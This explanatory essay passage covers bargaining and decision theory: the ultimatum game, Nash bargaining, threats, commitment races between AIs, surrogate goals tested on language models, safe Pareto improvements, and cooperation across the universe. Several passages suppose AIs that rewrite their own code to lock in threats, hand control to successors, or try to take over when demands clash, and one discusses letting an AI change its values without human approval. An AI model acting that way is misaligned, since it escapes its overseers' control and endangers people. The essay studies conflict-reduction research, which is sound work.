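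A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts. If the responder accepts 5/6 of the time, the proposer averages $5, the same as from a fair offer. The responder should therefore accept slightly less often, so that offering $4 earns the proposer less on average than a fair offer would. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* (2018) gives the acceptance probability for an offer of q dollars as (5/(10 − q))^1.01, where the exponent keeps the proposer's average from a low offer just below $5. The table compares this rule with how often people accept the same offers, according to one study that Yudkowsky cites.

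| Offer | Rule accepts | Proposer's average under the rule | Responder's average under the rule | People accept | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

Disagreement about fairness still wastes money under this rule. When a proposer offers $4 to a responder who thinks $5 is fair, they average about $8.33 between them and waste about $1.67. Compared with always accepting the offer, the rule costs the proposer about $1 and the responder about 67 cents. The responder accepts this loss so that nobody can profit by offering it $4 instead of $5. *Probabilistic Negotiation* adds that the responder shouldn't try to destroy all of the proposer's gains, because a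 low offer may be an honest mistake.

People reject offers of $3 or less much more often than the rule prescribes. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense when some responders are too lenient. If a responder accepts $3 offers 70% of the time, the proposer averages $4.90. But if more than one responder in fourteen accepts them 90% of the time, the proposer's average across all responders rises above $5, which makes low offers more profitable than an even split. The stricter responders then have to reject low offers more often to deter them.

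People also accept $2 much more readily when they know the proposer could not have offered more. That fits LDT, since a policy of rejecting $2 can't raise an offer already at its limit. A simple dislike of unequal outcomes wouldn't explain the difference, because it would apply in both cases. But a CDT agent that enjoyed punishing greedy proposers would behave the same way, so the finding doesn't show that people reason as LDT agents do.

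Yudkowsky's 2013 post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* applies the same principle to bargaining in general. Each agent lists the deals it will accept, starting with the one it considers fair. With the agent's own payoff first, the list might run (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). Each step down the list is worse for both agents, so the other side never gains by claiming a larger share, but two agents who honestly disagree about what is fair may still find a deal further down. The penalty for claiming more has to account for the other side's alternatives. Offering half as many paperclips at a lower price does not deter a customer who can get the same offer from another seller. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

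In the comments on the 2013 post, Armstrong proposed a less wasteful method, which gives each player the share that the other considers fair for it. If the proposer thinks a 6:4 split is fair and the responder thinks 5:5 is, the proposer gets $5 and the responder gets $4. This wastes only $1, and neither player can raise its own payoff by claiming more. Another commenter objected that greedy claims wouldn't lower a player's own payoff either, since a claim affects only the other player's payoff. A spiteful player could therefore claim the whole $10 at no loss to itself. Yudkowsky's small penalty gives even a spiteful player a reason to moderate its claim, provided that it puts its own payoff first.

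### The Nash bargaining solution

Yudkowsky's rule needs a fair share to start from but doesn't specify one. The best-known candidate is the Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). It applies to two parties who know which deals are possible and what each will get if they fail to agree, which economists call the disagreement point. The solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over that point.

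If the players get nothing when they disagree and each values every dollar equally, the solution maximises x(10 − x), so each gets $5. Nash showed that it is the only solution with certain reasonable properties:

- It leaves no possible gain unused.
- It treats the parties alike when their positions are alike.
- It doesn't depend on the units in which each party measures its gains.
- It stays the same if deals that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable.

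The third property is useful for agents with very different goals, because they don't need a common scale for comparing gardens with computation.

There is an argument that acausal trade leads to the same solution. Suppose one agent wants apples and the other wants oranges. The first can make 4 oranges by giving up 3 apples, and the second can make 4 apples by giving up 3 oranges. If both do this, the first gains 1 apple and the second gains 1 orange. They could trade more, but the terms get worse as the easy opportunities run out, so they have to decide where to stop.

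Let x and y be the two agents' total gains, and let p be a rate that converts units of the first agent's gain into units of the second's. The argument requires the gains to be equal at this rate, so that y = px, and no other possible deal to have a higher total value, px + y. Only the Nash solution satisfies both conditions. A small change in the deal, dx and dy, changes the product xy by y·dx + x·dy. Since y/x = p, dividing this by x gives p·dx + dy, which is the change in total value. So if the agents can use lotteries to mix deals, the deal with the highest product also has the highest total value at that rate.

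The mathematics is sound, but the first condition already assumes a kind of fairness. In an ordinary market, competition among many buyers and sellers sets the price. Two isolated agents have no competitors, so they could both gain at many different prices, like the buyer and seller of the only car in town. The argument shows what follows if the agents insist on balanced gains, but it doesn't show that they will insist on them.

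### Disagreement points and rival ideas of fairness

The Nash solution also depends heavily on what happens without a deal. If the proposer could get $4 elsewhere, the solution maximises (x − 4)(10 − x), which gives the proposer $7 and the responder $3. The result is the same if the proposer has no alternative but would make the responder lose $4 if they failed to agree. The proposer therefore gains as much from the power to harm the responder as from a good alternative.

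For acausal trade, the natural disagreement point is "no trade", but it is hard to say what agents would do without trade. A Nash equilibrium doesn't help as the disagreement point in the ultimatum game, because almost any split can be an equilibrium. The one that CDT players reach, $9.99 to one cent, already divides the whole $10, leaving nothing to bargain over. Setting the disagreement point at the worst that each agent could do to the other would turn trade into blackmail.

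The split also depends on how each party values money. Suppose the responder values money at the square root of the amount, so that $4 is worth only twice as much to it as $1. The Nash solution then gives it $3.33 instead of $5. The responder would do better by pretending to value every dollar equally. According to Yudkowsky, Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both use up all possible gains and remove the incentive to lie about one's values.

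Nash's solution has principled alternatives. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces some of Nash's conditions and derives a different unique solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose the responder has no use for more than $6. The Nash solution is still $5 each, because the limit rules out only other splits. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives the proposer $6.25 and the responder $3.75, which is 62.5% of the maximum for each.

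If the proposer follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution and the responder follows the Nash solution, the responder will accept an offer of $3.75 slightly less than 80% of the time. The proposer then averages just under $5 and the responder just under $3, so they waste about $2 on average even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, doubts that advanced AIs will all settle on the same idea of fairness. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni argues that the best way to bargain depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so AIs with different histories may learn different methods even if they share a decision theory. Partial rejection also deters only proposers who adjust to it, and a proposer who expected more lenient responders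 may have fixed its offer before learning of the policy.

DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before seeing that the other has done the same. It proposes making such failures less harmful without requiring the AIs to agree on what is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025), two programs first work out what their original strategies would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. Otherwise they follow their original strategies.

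In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their employers. The first assistant's employer values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, the other employer has the opposite preferences, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its employer's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. If the assistants can renegotiate, they can fall back on slot 3, which gives each employer 1.

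Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this approach can guarantee each player the lowest payoff it would get in any outcome that wastes nothing. That payoff is 1 in the meeting example, but zero in a simple split of $10, because giving everything to the other player wastes nothing. The guarantee doesn't help in the ultimatum game, but it could be valuable where failing to agree would lead to a war that left both sides with payoffs below zero.

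Decision theory shows that a responder whose policy others can predict need not accept an offer of one cent, and it gives the responder a way to refuse so that proposers don't profit from greed. But it doesn't determine that $5 is the fair share. Yudkowsky regards fairness here as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. An even split is an obvious Schelling point for similar agents in similar positions. Agents with different goals, alternatives and powers to harm have no equally obvious choice, and civilisations that can never meet can't tell each other which split they have in mind.

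## Threats and the race to commit first

An agent with the power to harm others can sometimes take some of what they have and give nothing in return. In an example from *On Functional Decision Theory*, Stormy learns of an indiscretion by Donald and considers demanding hush money. If Donald refuses and exposes her, both are worse off, because his secret comes out and everyone learns that she is a blackmailer. Once she has made the demand, Donald does better by paying. Stormy knows this, so she benefits from making the demand.

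A threat is a conditional plan to harm someone, made to change their behaviour, even though carrying it out would also hurt oneself. Someone who defies a threat may end up much worse off than if nobody had made it, which isn't true of someone who declines an offer. By this test, a responder who rejects an offer of $1 out of $10 isn't making a threat, because the proposer ends up with nothing, which is what it would have had without the responder.

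The test for a threat depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people can disagree about that. Suppose a firm has let its neighbour use its spare computers for years, and now says it will stop unless the neighbour pays. This is a threat if the neighbour was entitled to expect the arrangement to continue, and an offer to sell something if not. Two agents who have resolved never to give in to threats may therefore disagree about which of them is making one.

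### The cost of paying and the cost of refusing

Suppose a threatener demands a payment of 10. If the target refuses, the threatener can do damage that costs the target 50 and the threatener 1.

A CDT target that receives a credible threat pays, because losing 10 is better than losing 50. An EDT target pays too, since it already knows the threat has arrived. A threatener who can predict this gains 10 by making the threat.

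However, the threat has to be credible. Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 1 and gains nothing by carrying out the threat, so a CDT threatener would back down unless it had bound itself in advance. An AI might bind itself by changing its own code, or by handing control to a successor it built to carry out the threat.

A target that follows FDT considers how its policy affects the number of threats it receives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it should refuse, because if threateners can predict the refusal, those who threaten only for gain will leave it alone, and it loses nothing by refusing.

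Deterrence requires threateners to be quite sure that the target will refuse. A threatener that thinks the target will refuse with probability q expects to gain 10(1 − q) − q, which is positive whenever q is below 10/11, or about 91%. Even a threatener that is 80% sure of a refusal expects to gain 1.2. The less a threatener loses by carrying out a threat, the harder the threat is to deter. If it lost 10 instead of 1, a 50% chance of refusal would be enough to deter it.

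Some agents may also threaten and follow through whatever the target's policy is, out of malice, error or an earlier commitment. Suppose there are 100 potential threateners, and a share f of them will do this. If the target always pays, all 100 threaten it, and it loses 1,000 in total. If it always refuses, only the share f threaten it, and it loses 50 to each of them.

| Share who carry on regardless | Target's loss if it always pays | Target's loss if it always refuses |
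|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 250 |
| 20% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Refusing is better when f is below 1/5. In general, f must be below the demand divided by the threatened harm. If the harm were 1,000 and the demand still 10, the threshold would fall to 1%. An agent that faces catastrophic threats therefore needs to know a lot about who might threaten it before it can safely commit to refusing.

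### Objections to refusing

Suppose a blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and will keep it for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT advises you not to pay, which Schwarz calls "insane". He says you should pay, because you are already being blackmailed and no choice you make now can change that. The disagreement is about updatelessness, as in the case of the bomb in the left-hand box, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

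Schwarz also points out that a CDT agent can resist blackmail if it has the right values. If Donald is so proud that he would rather bring Stormy down with him than submit, refusing is his best choice. Stormy can foresee this, so she doesn't blackmail him. In the numerical example, the target loses 40 more by refusing than by paying, so it will refuse if it values not submitting at more than 40.

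Spite could also make a CDT target refuse, but it would have to be strong. Refusal leaves the threatener 11 units worse off, because it misses a payment of 10 and spends 1 on carrying out the threat. The target would refuse only if it valued each unit the threatener lost at more than about 3.6 units of its own. Unlike pride about not submitting, spite this strong towards everyone would make an agent dangerous to others, since it would gladly give up 3 units to destroy 1 of somebody else's.

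Another objection is that a threatener can make itself insensitive to refusal. An LDT agent refuses threats only because refusing affects whether they are made. It would pay 10 for a flood barrier that prevented damage of 50, since the river doesn't respond to its policy. A threatener could try to become equally unresponsive by deleting the code that makes it respond to the target's policy.

Yudkowsky's treatment of the robot that rejects every offer below $9 suggests asking how the threatener became so stubborn. If it made itself stubborn because it expected to profit, a policy of refusing such threateners would have removed its reason. The target should therefore refuse a machine that made itself stubborn for profit, but should still buy a barrier against a flood, since refusing to buy one would not make floods less likely.

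This answer works only if the target knows the threatener's history and the threatener knew the target's policy. A threatener that committed early may have guessed the policy wrong. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that everyone can regret a conflict afterwards even if they were willing to risk it beforehand. In the example, the threatener that is 80% sure of a refusal still has good reason to commit to its threat. If the target refuses, the threatener loses 1 and the target loses 50, even though each followed a policy that looked best in advance.

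### The race to commit

Agents who expect others to make commitments have a reason to make their own sooner. In the game of chicken, for example, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how racing to commit could go wrong among "consequentialists", agents who care only about the consequences of their choices and not about how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because they adapt to whatever incentives others set.

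Suppose two AIs are bargaining over 100 units of a resource. Each can commit to demanding 60 or wait and see what the other does. If one commits and the other waits, the best option for the one that waited is to accept the remaining 40. If both wait, they split the resource evenly. If both commit, their demands are incompatible, so they fight and get nothing.

| | Second waits | Second commits to 60 |
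|---|---|---|
| **First waits** | 50 each | 40 for the first, 60 for the second |
| **First commits to 60** | 60 for the first, 40 for the second | 0 for each |

If the other AI commits with probability p, committing yields 60(1 − p) on average and waiting yields 50 − 10p, so committing is better when p is below 1/5. If each AI thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will commit, each expects 54 from committing and 49 from waiting, so both commit and get nothing.

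A more destructive war makes the AIs more cautious. If fighting left each of them with −50 instead of 0, committing would be better only when p was below 1/10. But each AI may also realise that the other has become more cautious, which makes committing look safer again.

An agent is effectively second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own. It can learn of it through prediction as well as observation, so the agent that commits earlier in time may still be second. Kokotajlo thinks acausal trade would intensify the race. Many agents might be predicting one another's thoughts, so bluffing would be impossible, and each would be under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer.

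Even well-meant commitments can clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into all-out war. In the ultimatum game, the same disagreement wasted only about $2 on average.

Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI might fail to foresee this problem, because the pressure to commit early pushes the decision back to a time when the AI knows less and may not yet be as wise as the people who can see the problem. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She could have come to harm if she had been able to bind herself to the threat.

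Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why AIs might be different:

- They could make drastic commitments by editing their code, and could more easily prove that they had done so.
- Some would be hard to retaliate against.
- Reputation might restrain them less, particularly if they didn't expect to meet many other powerful agents.

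People do threaten and fight each other, especially where no authority stops them. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to rush into a commitment would also fall for other "act now" arguments, and so would never become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but wouldn't count on it.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a major problem, but would not be surprised if solving bargaining turned out to matter more than giving AIs the right values. An AI with good values that got into fights with agents elsewhere could do so much harm that people would wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

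### Why a bargainer may prefer not to look

DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why an agent might not want to check what the other side has demanded before making its own demand, even though checking could help it avoid incompatible demands. Suppose that Alice has registered her bargaining program on a server that both sides trust, and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. Reading it would suggest that Bob intends to adapt to whatever it demands, so Alice has a reason to include a clause that makes the program demand more if Bob has looked.

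In the demand game, Alice's program might demand 60 if Bob has looked at it and 50 otherwise. If Bob looks, he avoids any risk of incompatible demands but gets only 40. If he commits to 50 without looking, he gets 50 if Alice's program works this way, but nothing if it demands 60 from everyone. Committing to 50 without looking has a higher expected payoff than looking if he thinks the chance that the demands are compatible is above 80%.

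Bob could instead write a program that starts with a high demand and lowers it if the two demands conflict. But Alice can add a clause for that too, making her program demand more from any program that would back down. Bob may then prefer an unconditional demand, even though it could lead to a fight.

A shared decision theory might not help bargainers predict each other either. Alice and Bob could both follow LDT but model the situation differently, notice different evidence or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways. DiGiovanni expects rational agents to fall into clusters, and thinks similarity allows accurate predictions only within a cluster. Past behaviour is also an uncertain guide, because it may come from dealings with much lower stakes. DiGiovanni therefore doubts that AI bargainers will predict each other well enough to reach a Nash equilibrium, but doesn't think conflict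 is inevitable.

Ignorance can even protect an agent that isn't ready to commit. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni imagines that Alice wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but can't yet prove that she will follow it. In the meantime, Bob might commit to demanding 70% of a resource, hoping that she will learn of it and settle for 30%. Alice can remove that incentive by showing Bob that she has cut herself off from news of his commitments. But Bob might also cut himself off from news of hers, and if her program later demands 50%, neither will have had a chance to adjust.

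### Updateless agents and unforeseen possibilities

An updateless agent seems well suited to such a world, because it doesn't simply give in when it learns what someone else has committed to. But Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. If an AI does this before it understands its situation, it may lock in mistakes.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate the danger with another game of chicken. A predictor drives first and knows exactly how Alice will respond. Alice gets −10 if they crash. If she would swerve on seeing the predictor go straight, the predictor goes straight and she gets −1. If her policy is to go straight whatever she sees, the predictor swerves and she gets 0.

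Some predictors, however, may be "crazy" and go straight whatever Alice's policy is. If the probability of meeting one is c, Alice loses 10c on average by always going straight, and 1 by swerving when the predictor goes straight. She should plan to swerve if c is above 1/10. The threshold for threats is calculated the same way, by dividing the loss from giving in by the loss from a clash.

Now suppose it has never occurred to Alice that a predictor might be crazy. She adopts the policy of always going straight and is certain that the predictor will swerve. Then the predictor goes straight. Macé and colleagues distinguish two ways in which she could respond:

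- A closed-minded Alice sticks to her policy and crashes.
- An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, if she had thought of them. She then follows the policy that would have been best given that probability.

If the open-minded Alice decides that the probability should have been 1/2, she compares an average loss of 5 with a loss of 1, and swerves. She is still updateless, because she uses the probability from before the game and doesn't count the fact that this predictor has just gone straight. If she decides that the probability should have been only 5%, she keeps going straight, even though a crash is now certain.

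Open-mindedness can leave Alice open to exploitation. A normal predictor may realise that she will swerve once she learns that crazy predictors exist, and go straight to teach her this. She then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that when agents can discover new possibilities, no rule can always both protect them from this kind of exploitation and follow the policy they now think would have been best. The researchers prefer the second goal, and accept that an open-minded agent will sometimes be exploited. But this gives other agents a reason to behave strangely before Alice has thought of the possibility, so the race to influence her continues.

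A commenter on LessWrong suggested a broader commitment that an AI could make. The AI would commit that, once it understands what a reasonable process for making commitments would have been, it will act as though it had followed that process all along. It could make this one simple commitment straight away and do the difficult thinking later. The commenter didn't think this would obviously work, but guessed that it would probably work well enough in practice.

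How well such a promise works depends largely on whether others would respect it. Another AI might not believe it, or might make an aggressive demand in the hope that a reasonable process would recommend giving in. Two sincere AIs could also disagree about which process was reasonable, just as they could disagree about whether to use the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution. The commitment protects an AI better against its own early ignorance than against lasting disagreements with other AIs.

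### Surrogate goals

Another approach is to make threats less harmful if they happen. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of anything the AI's owner cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later.

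*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a surrogate goal. Alice tells Bob's AI that she will spend $100 on hostile advertisements about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could have instructed his AI to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on those advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This costs her the same and is just as likely to work, but if the AI refuses and she follows through, Bob's business is unharmed.

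Using the earlier numbers, suppose the target pays 80% of the time and the threatener carries out the threat whenever the target refuses. With an ordinary threat, the target loses 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 on average. With a surrogate threat that costs the threatener the same to carry out, the target loses only 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The threatener gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1 = 7.8 on average in both cases.

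A surrogate goal doesn't prevent extortion, since the target still gives in as often as before. But it can help even an agent that always refuses. If 5% of potential threateners threaten that agent anyway, it loses an average of 2.5 per potential threatener, and it would lose nothing if they all used surrogate threats. But threateners who want to do harm for its own sake would have no reason to switch to surrogate threats.

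Threateners must also believe that the AI really cares about the surrogate goal. Once someone threatens to burn money, Bob and his AI know that the threat is harmless to Bob, so they will be tempted to ignore it. If Alice expects this, she will go back to threatening the business. Even if she believes that the AI cares equally about both, she has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat. Bob could give her one by making the AI slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats, or by making it care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that a cheaper surrogate threat would work just as well.

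Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could follow a surrogate goal, using 101 scenarios. Each contained an ordinary threat and a threat to burn money that would cost the threatener the same. The aim was for a model to respond to both threats in the same way. The researchers tried instructions alone, extra training on examples, and a procedure that divided the task into three steps:

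1. Decide whether the message contains a surrogate threat.
2. If it does, rewrite it as the corresponding ordinary threat.
3. Respond to the rewritten message in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The fresh context matters because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less willing to give in. A variant of this procedure trained the model to do the rewriting. The three-step procedure and the extra training on examples matched the intended behaviour about equally well, and far better than instructions alone. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. An example of a side effect is a model trying to stop people burning money when nobody was threatening it.

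The training experiments used GPT-3.5, an old and comparatively weak model, so they are weak evidence of how well training would work on current systems. The tests also measured only the models' responses to threats in written scenarios, not whether a real opponent would believe that an AI had a surrogate goal and change its threats accordingly.

### Making conflict less costly without agreeing on a split

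Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a concept that Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that does this no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair or on what would have happened without the change.

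Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this can work in a game of chicken. Two players each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and reveal their choices at the same time. They have already committed to actions that depend on what they both write. The table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| Choices | Original game | Game on paper |
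|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The better payoffs come from having the second player concede, which in the original game gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more, but conceding produces a total of 8, compared with 6 for the best of the other outcomes. If the first player writes "dare" on its paper and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If the first player writes "swerve", the second still concedes, and the first pays it 5 if it wrote "dare" or 4 if it wrote "swerve". If both write "dare", a lottery makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

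Each payoff in the paper game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice a player prefers, whatever it believes about the other player, so a player who would have dared in the original game should also dare in the paper game. No outcome is worse for either player than it was in the original game.

A simple agreement might not be possible. Suppose that each player is 95% sure that the other will swerve. Each then expects 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 4.3 from daring. Both would turn down a coin flip to decide who swerves, because it would give each an average of only 3. But both prefer the paper game, in which daring has an expected payoff of 4.65. If both then dare, they get −2 each instead of −9, though they still disagree about who should swerve.

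Sauerberg and Oesterheld also found that players can benefit from being able to destroy some of their own gains. Improving the outcome for one player sometimes unavoidably improves it for the other, which could change how they play. If the second player can commit to destroying its extra gain, the players can improve the first player's outcome without changing the second's incentives. The players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the contents of the papers. This can produce an improvement in nearly every game except those where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, the new methods found improvements more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Payments between the players helped the most.

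All these results assume that players will treat the new game like the old one, and that they can bind themselves before it starts. DiGiovanni and colleagues proposed an alternative, renegotiation, which changes only what happens when the original strategies clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs are negotiating over which values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that, if the demands clash, each will try to take over without using the device. AIs could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, much as armies have sometimes let single combat decide a battle.

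Renegotiation guarantees each side no more than it would get by conceding everything. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* shows that this guarantee can't be improved in general, because agents with certain beliefs would have no incentive to adopt a strategy that guaranteed them more.

An arrangement that is better for everyone once the bargaining positions are fixed may change the positions that agents choose. An AI that expects a failed negotiation to do little harm might demand 60% where it would otherwise have demanded 50%. Its opponent would foresee this and might refuse to take part in the arrangement. DiGiovanni is therefore looking for conditions that would reassure the opponent. One is that the AI makes the same demands whether or not the opponent takes part. A stricter condition is that it makes the demands it would have chosen had it known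 in advance that the opponent wouldn't take part. An AI that demands 60% from everyone because it expects most opponents to take part satisfies the first condition but not the second.

The parties may also prefer different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. And an early mistake could prevent an AI from using any of them. For example, its developers might sensibly forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. An agent might also demand too much if it sets its demands before adopting a surrogate goal, because it knows that it won't suffer from the threats those demands provoke.

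### How much extortion there might be

Estimates of whether powerful agents would gain more from trade than they lose to threats are largely guesswork. The LessWrong commenter who proposed the commitment to a reasonable process thought it unlikely that more than 5% of usable resources, weighted by how much people care about them, would go to extortionists. The commenter guessed that additional gains from trade might be worth about 10% of the value of our universe, but was "wildly uncertain" about both figures. One reason the commenter gave was that carrying out threats wastes resources, so agents have an incentive to avoid it.

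The other commenter was more pessimistic about commitment races, and also worried that some AIs elsewhere might be easy to manipulate and that misaligned and better-intentioned AIs would compete to control them. The first commenter found this worry reasonable but doubted that extorting other civilisations would account for much of the value at stake.

The two percentages do not show whether trade outweighs threats. That depends less on how often agents give in to threats than on how often threateners carry them out, because resources that victims hand over still benefit someone, whereas executed threats can create outcomes much worse than nothing. The more optimistic commenter guessed that the worst use of a given amount of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good. If so, devoting 2% of resources to executing the worst threats would cancel out a 10% gain from trade.

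## Civilisations that can never meet

If a civilisation exists 40 billion light years away, nothing either of us does from now on will reach the other. The most developed proposal for trading with such a civilisation is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). An agent that practises ECL spends some of its resources on what distant, similar reasoners value, because doing so is evidence that they are spending some of theirs on what it values. Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) introduced the idea as multiverse-wide superrationality.

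Oesterheld starts with a variant of Hofstadter's game, for 20 people who think alike about strange decision problems. Each sends in a "C", which gives every other player $2, or a "D", which gives the sender $5. If everyone sends D, they get $5 each, and if everyone sends C, they get $38 each. Suppose that each of the other 19 players copies a player's choice with probability b and otherwise chooses independently. Sending C then earns the player an extra 19 × $2 × b from the others on average, which is more than the $5 from sending D if b is above 5/38, or about 13%. With a million players, b would only have to be above about 1 in 400,000. A very weak correlation may therefore justify cooperating with a million strangers, even if it is far too weak to justify cooperating with one.

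The players in Oesterheld's cosmic version are civilisations. One cares only about reducing suffering and has already removed nearly all of it from its surroundings. More work on suffering there would gain it 1 unit, while the same effort spent on art, science and happy communities would be worth 100 units under other value systems. Elsewhere, a civilisation that loves art has filled its world with art but done nothing about wars or the suffering of wild animals. Each could do a lot for what the other values while giving up little of what it values itself.

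### What ECL requires

ECL requires a universe with a great many agents, and there are several reasons to think we live in one. Measurements show that space is very close to flat. In the standard model, space that is exactly flat or negatively curved is infinite, unless it loops back on itself. Positively curved space is finite but may still be huge. Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk calculated in 2011 that, with 99% probability, the whole universe is at least 251 times as large as the part we can observe. Nobody knows how rare civilisations are, so that size alone wouldn't guarantee many of them, but an infinite universe would almost certainly contain many.

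Two other theories also imply a very large world. In eternal inflation, a popular account of the early universe, new "bubble universes" form without end. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world splits into branches whenever a quantum event has several possible outcomes. In a 2011 survey of experts, 18% favoured that interpretation. The world is very large if any one of these theories is right. But no measurement can show that the curvature is exactly zero, or that regions we can't see resemble our own, so belief in a large universe rests partly on extrapolation. Someone unsure about it might still act on ECL, because if the universe is small they lose only the modest sacrifice they made.

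The agents must also reason alike but have different goals, since agents with identical goals would have nothing to trade. Oesterheld argues that how an agent reasons does not determine what it wants, so two civilisations could think about this problem the same way and still have different goals.

Their values must extend to places they will never see. Lukas Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* (2023) calls such values universe-wide. Someone has them if, on learning that their choices affected an enormous number of remote worlds, they would think those effects mattered most. A distant stranger must also be able to serve these values. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* (2024), a collection of replies to objections, gives the example of an agent who wants to have ice cream itself, which nobody in another light cone can help with.

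The agent also needs a decision theory that takes into account correlations between its decisions and those of other agents. EDT is the simplest example. FDT probably qualifies too, although it is unclear how it treats agents who are similar but not identical.

### When helping pays

In Oesterheld's letter game, no other player cares about your bank account. But a universe large enough to contain many trading partners also contains many agents who share your values. If you help others, that is evidence that these agents will help others too, and what they give up to do so is a loss by your standards.

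Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of its own value to produce 3 units for another value system, and agents with those other values can do the same for its values. Let s be the amount by which its decision to help raises the expected number of helpers who share its values, including itself. Let o be the amount by which that decision raises the expected number of helpers with the other values. Its values then lose s units and gain 3o units, so helping benefits its values when 3o exceeds s.

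Suppose there are a million agents with each set of values, and one agent's decision to help makes each like-minded agent 2 percentage points more likely to help and each of the others 1 point more likely. Then s is 20,000 and o is 10,000, so the agent's values gain 30,000 and lose 20,000. If the others became only half a point more likely to help, its values would gain 15,000 and still lose 20,000, so the agent should keep its resources.

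If both influences were a thousand times weaker, s would be 20 and o would be 10, and helping would still be worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on how strongly the agent correlates with one group compared with the other. With a single partner and no like-minded agents, s is 1 and o is the chance that the partner copies the agent. Helping is then worthwhile if o is above one third, the cost divided by the benefit, which is the same threshold as for near-copies.

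In an infinite universe, s and o could both be infinite, and comparing them would make no sense. One remedy is to compare gains and losses within a finite region and then let the region grow. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* treats infinity as a problem for anyone who wants to add up value across the universe, whether or not they accept ECL. It says that no solution is fully satisfactory.

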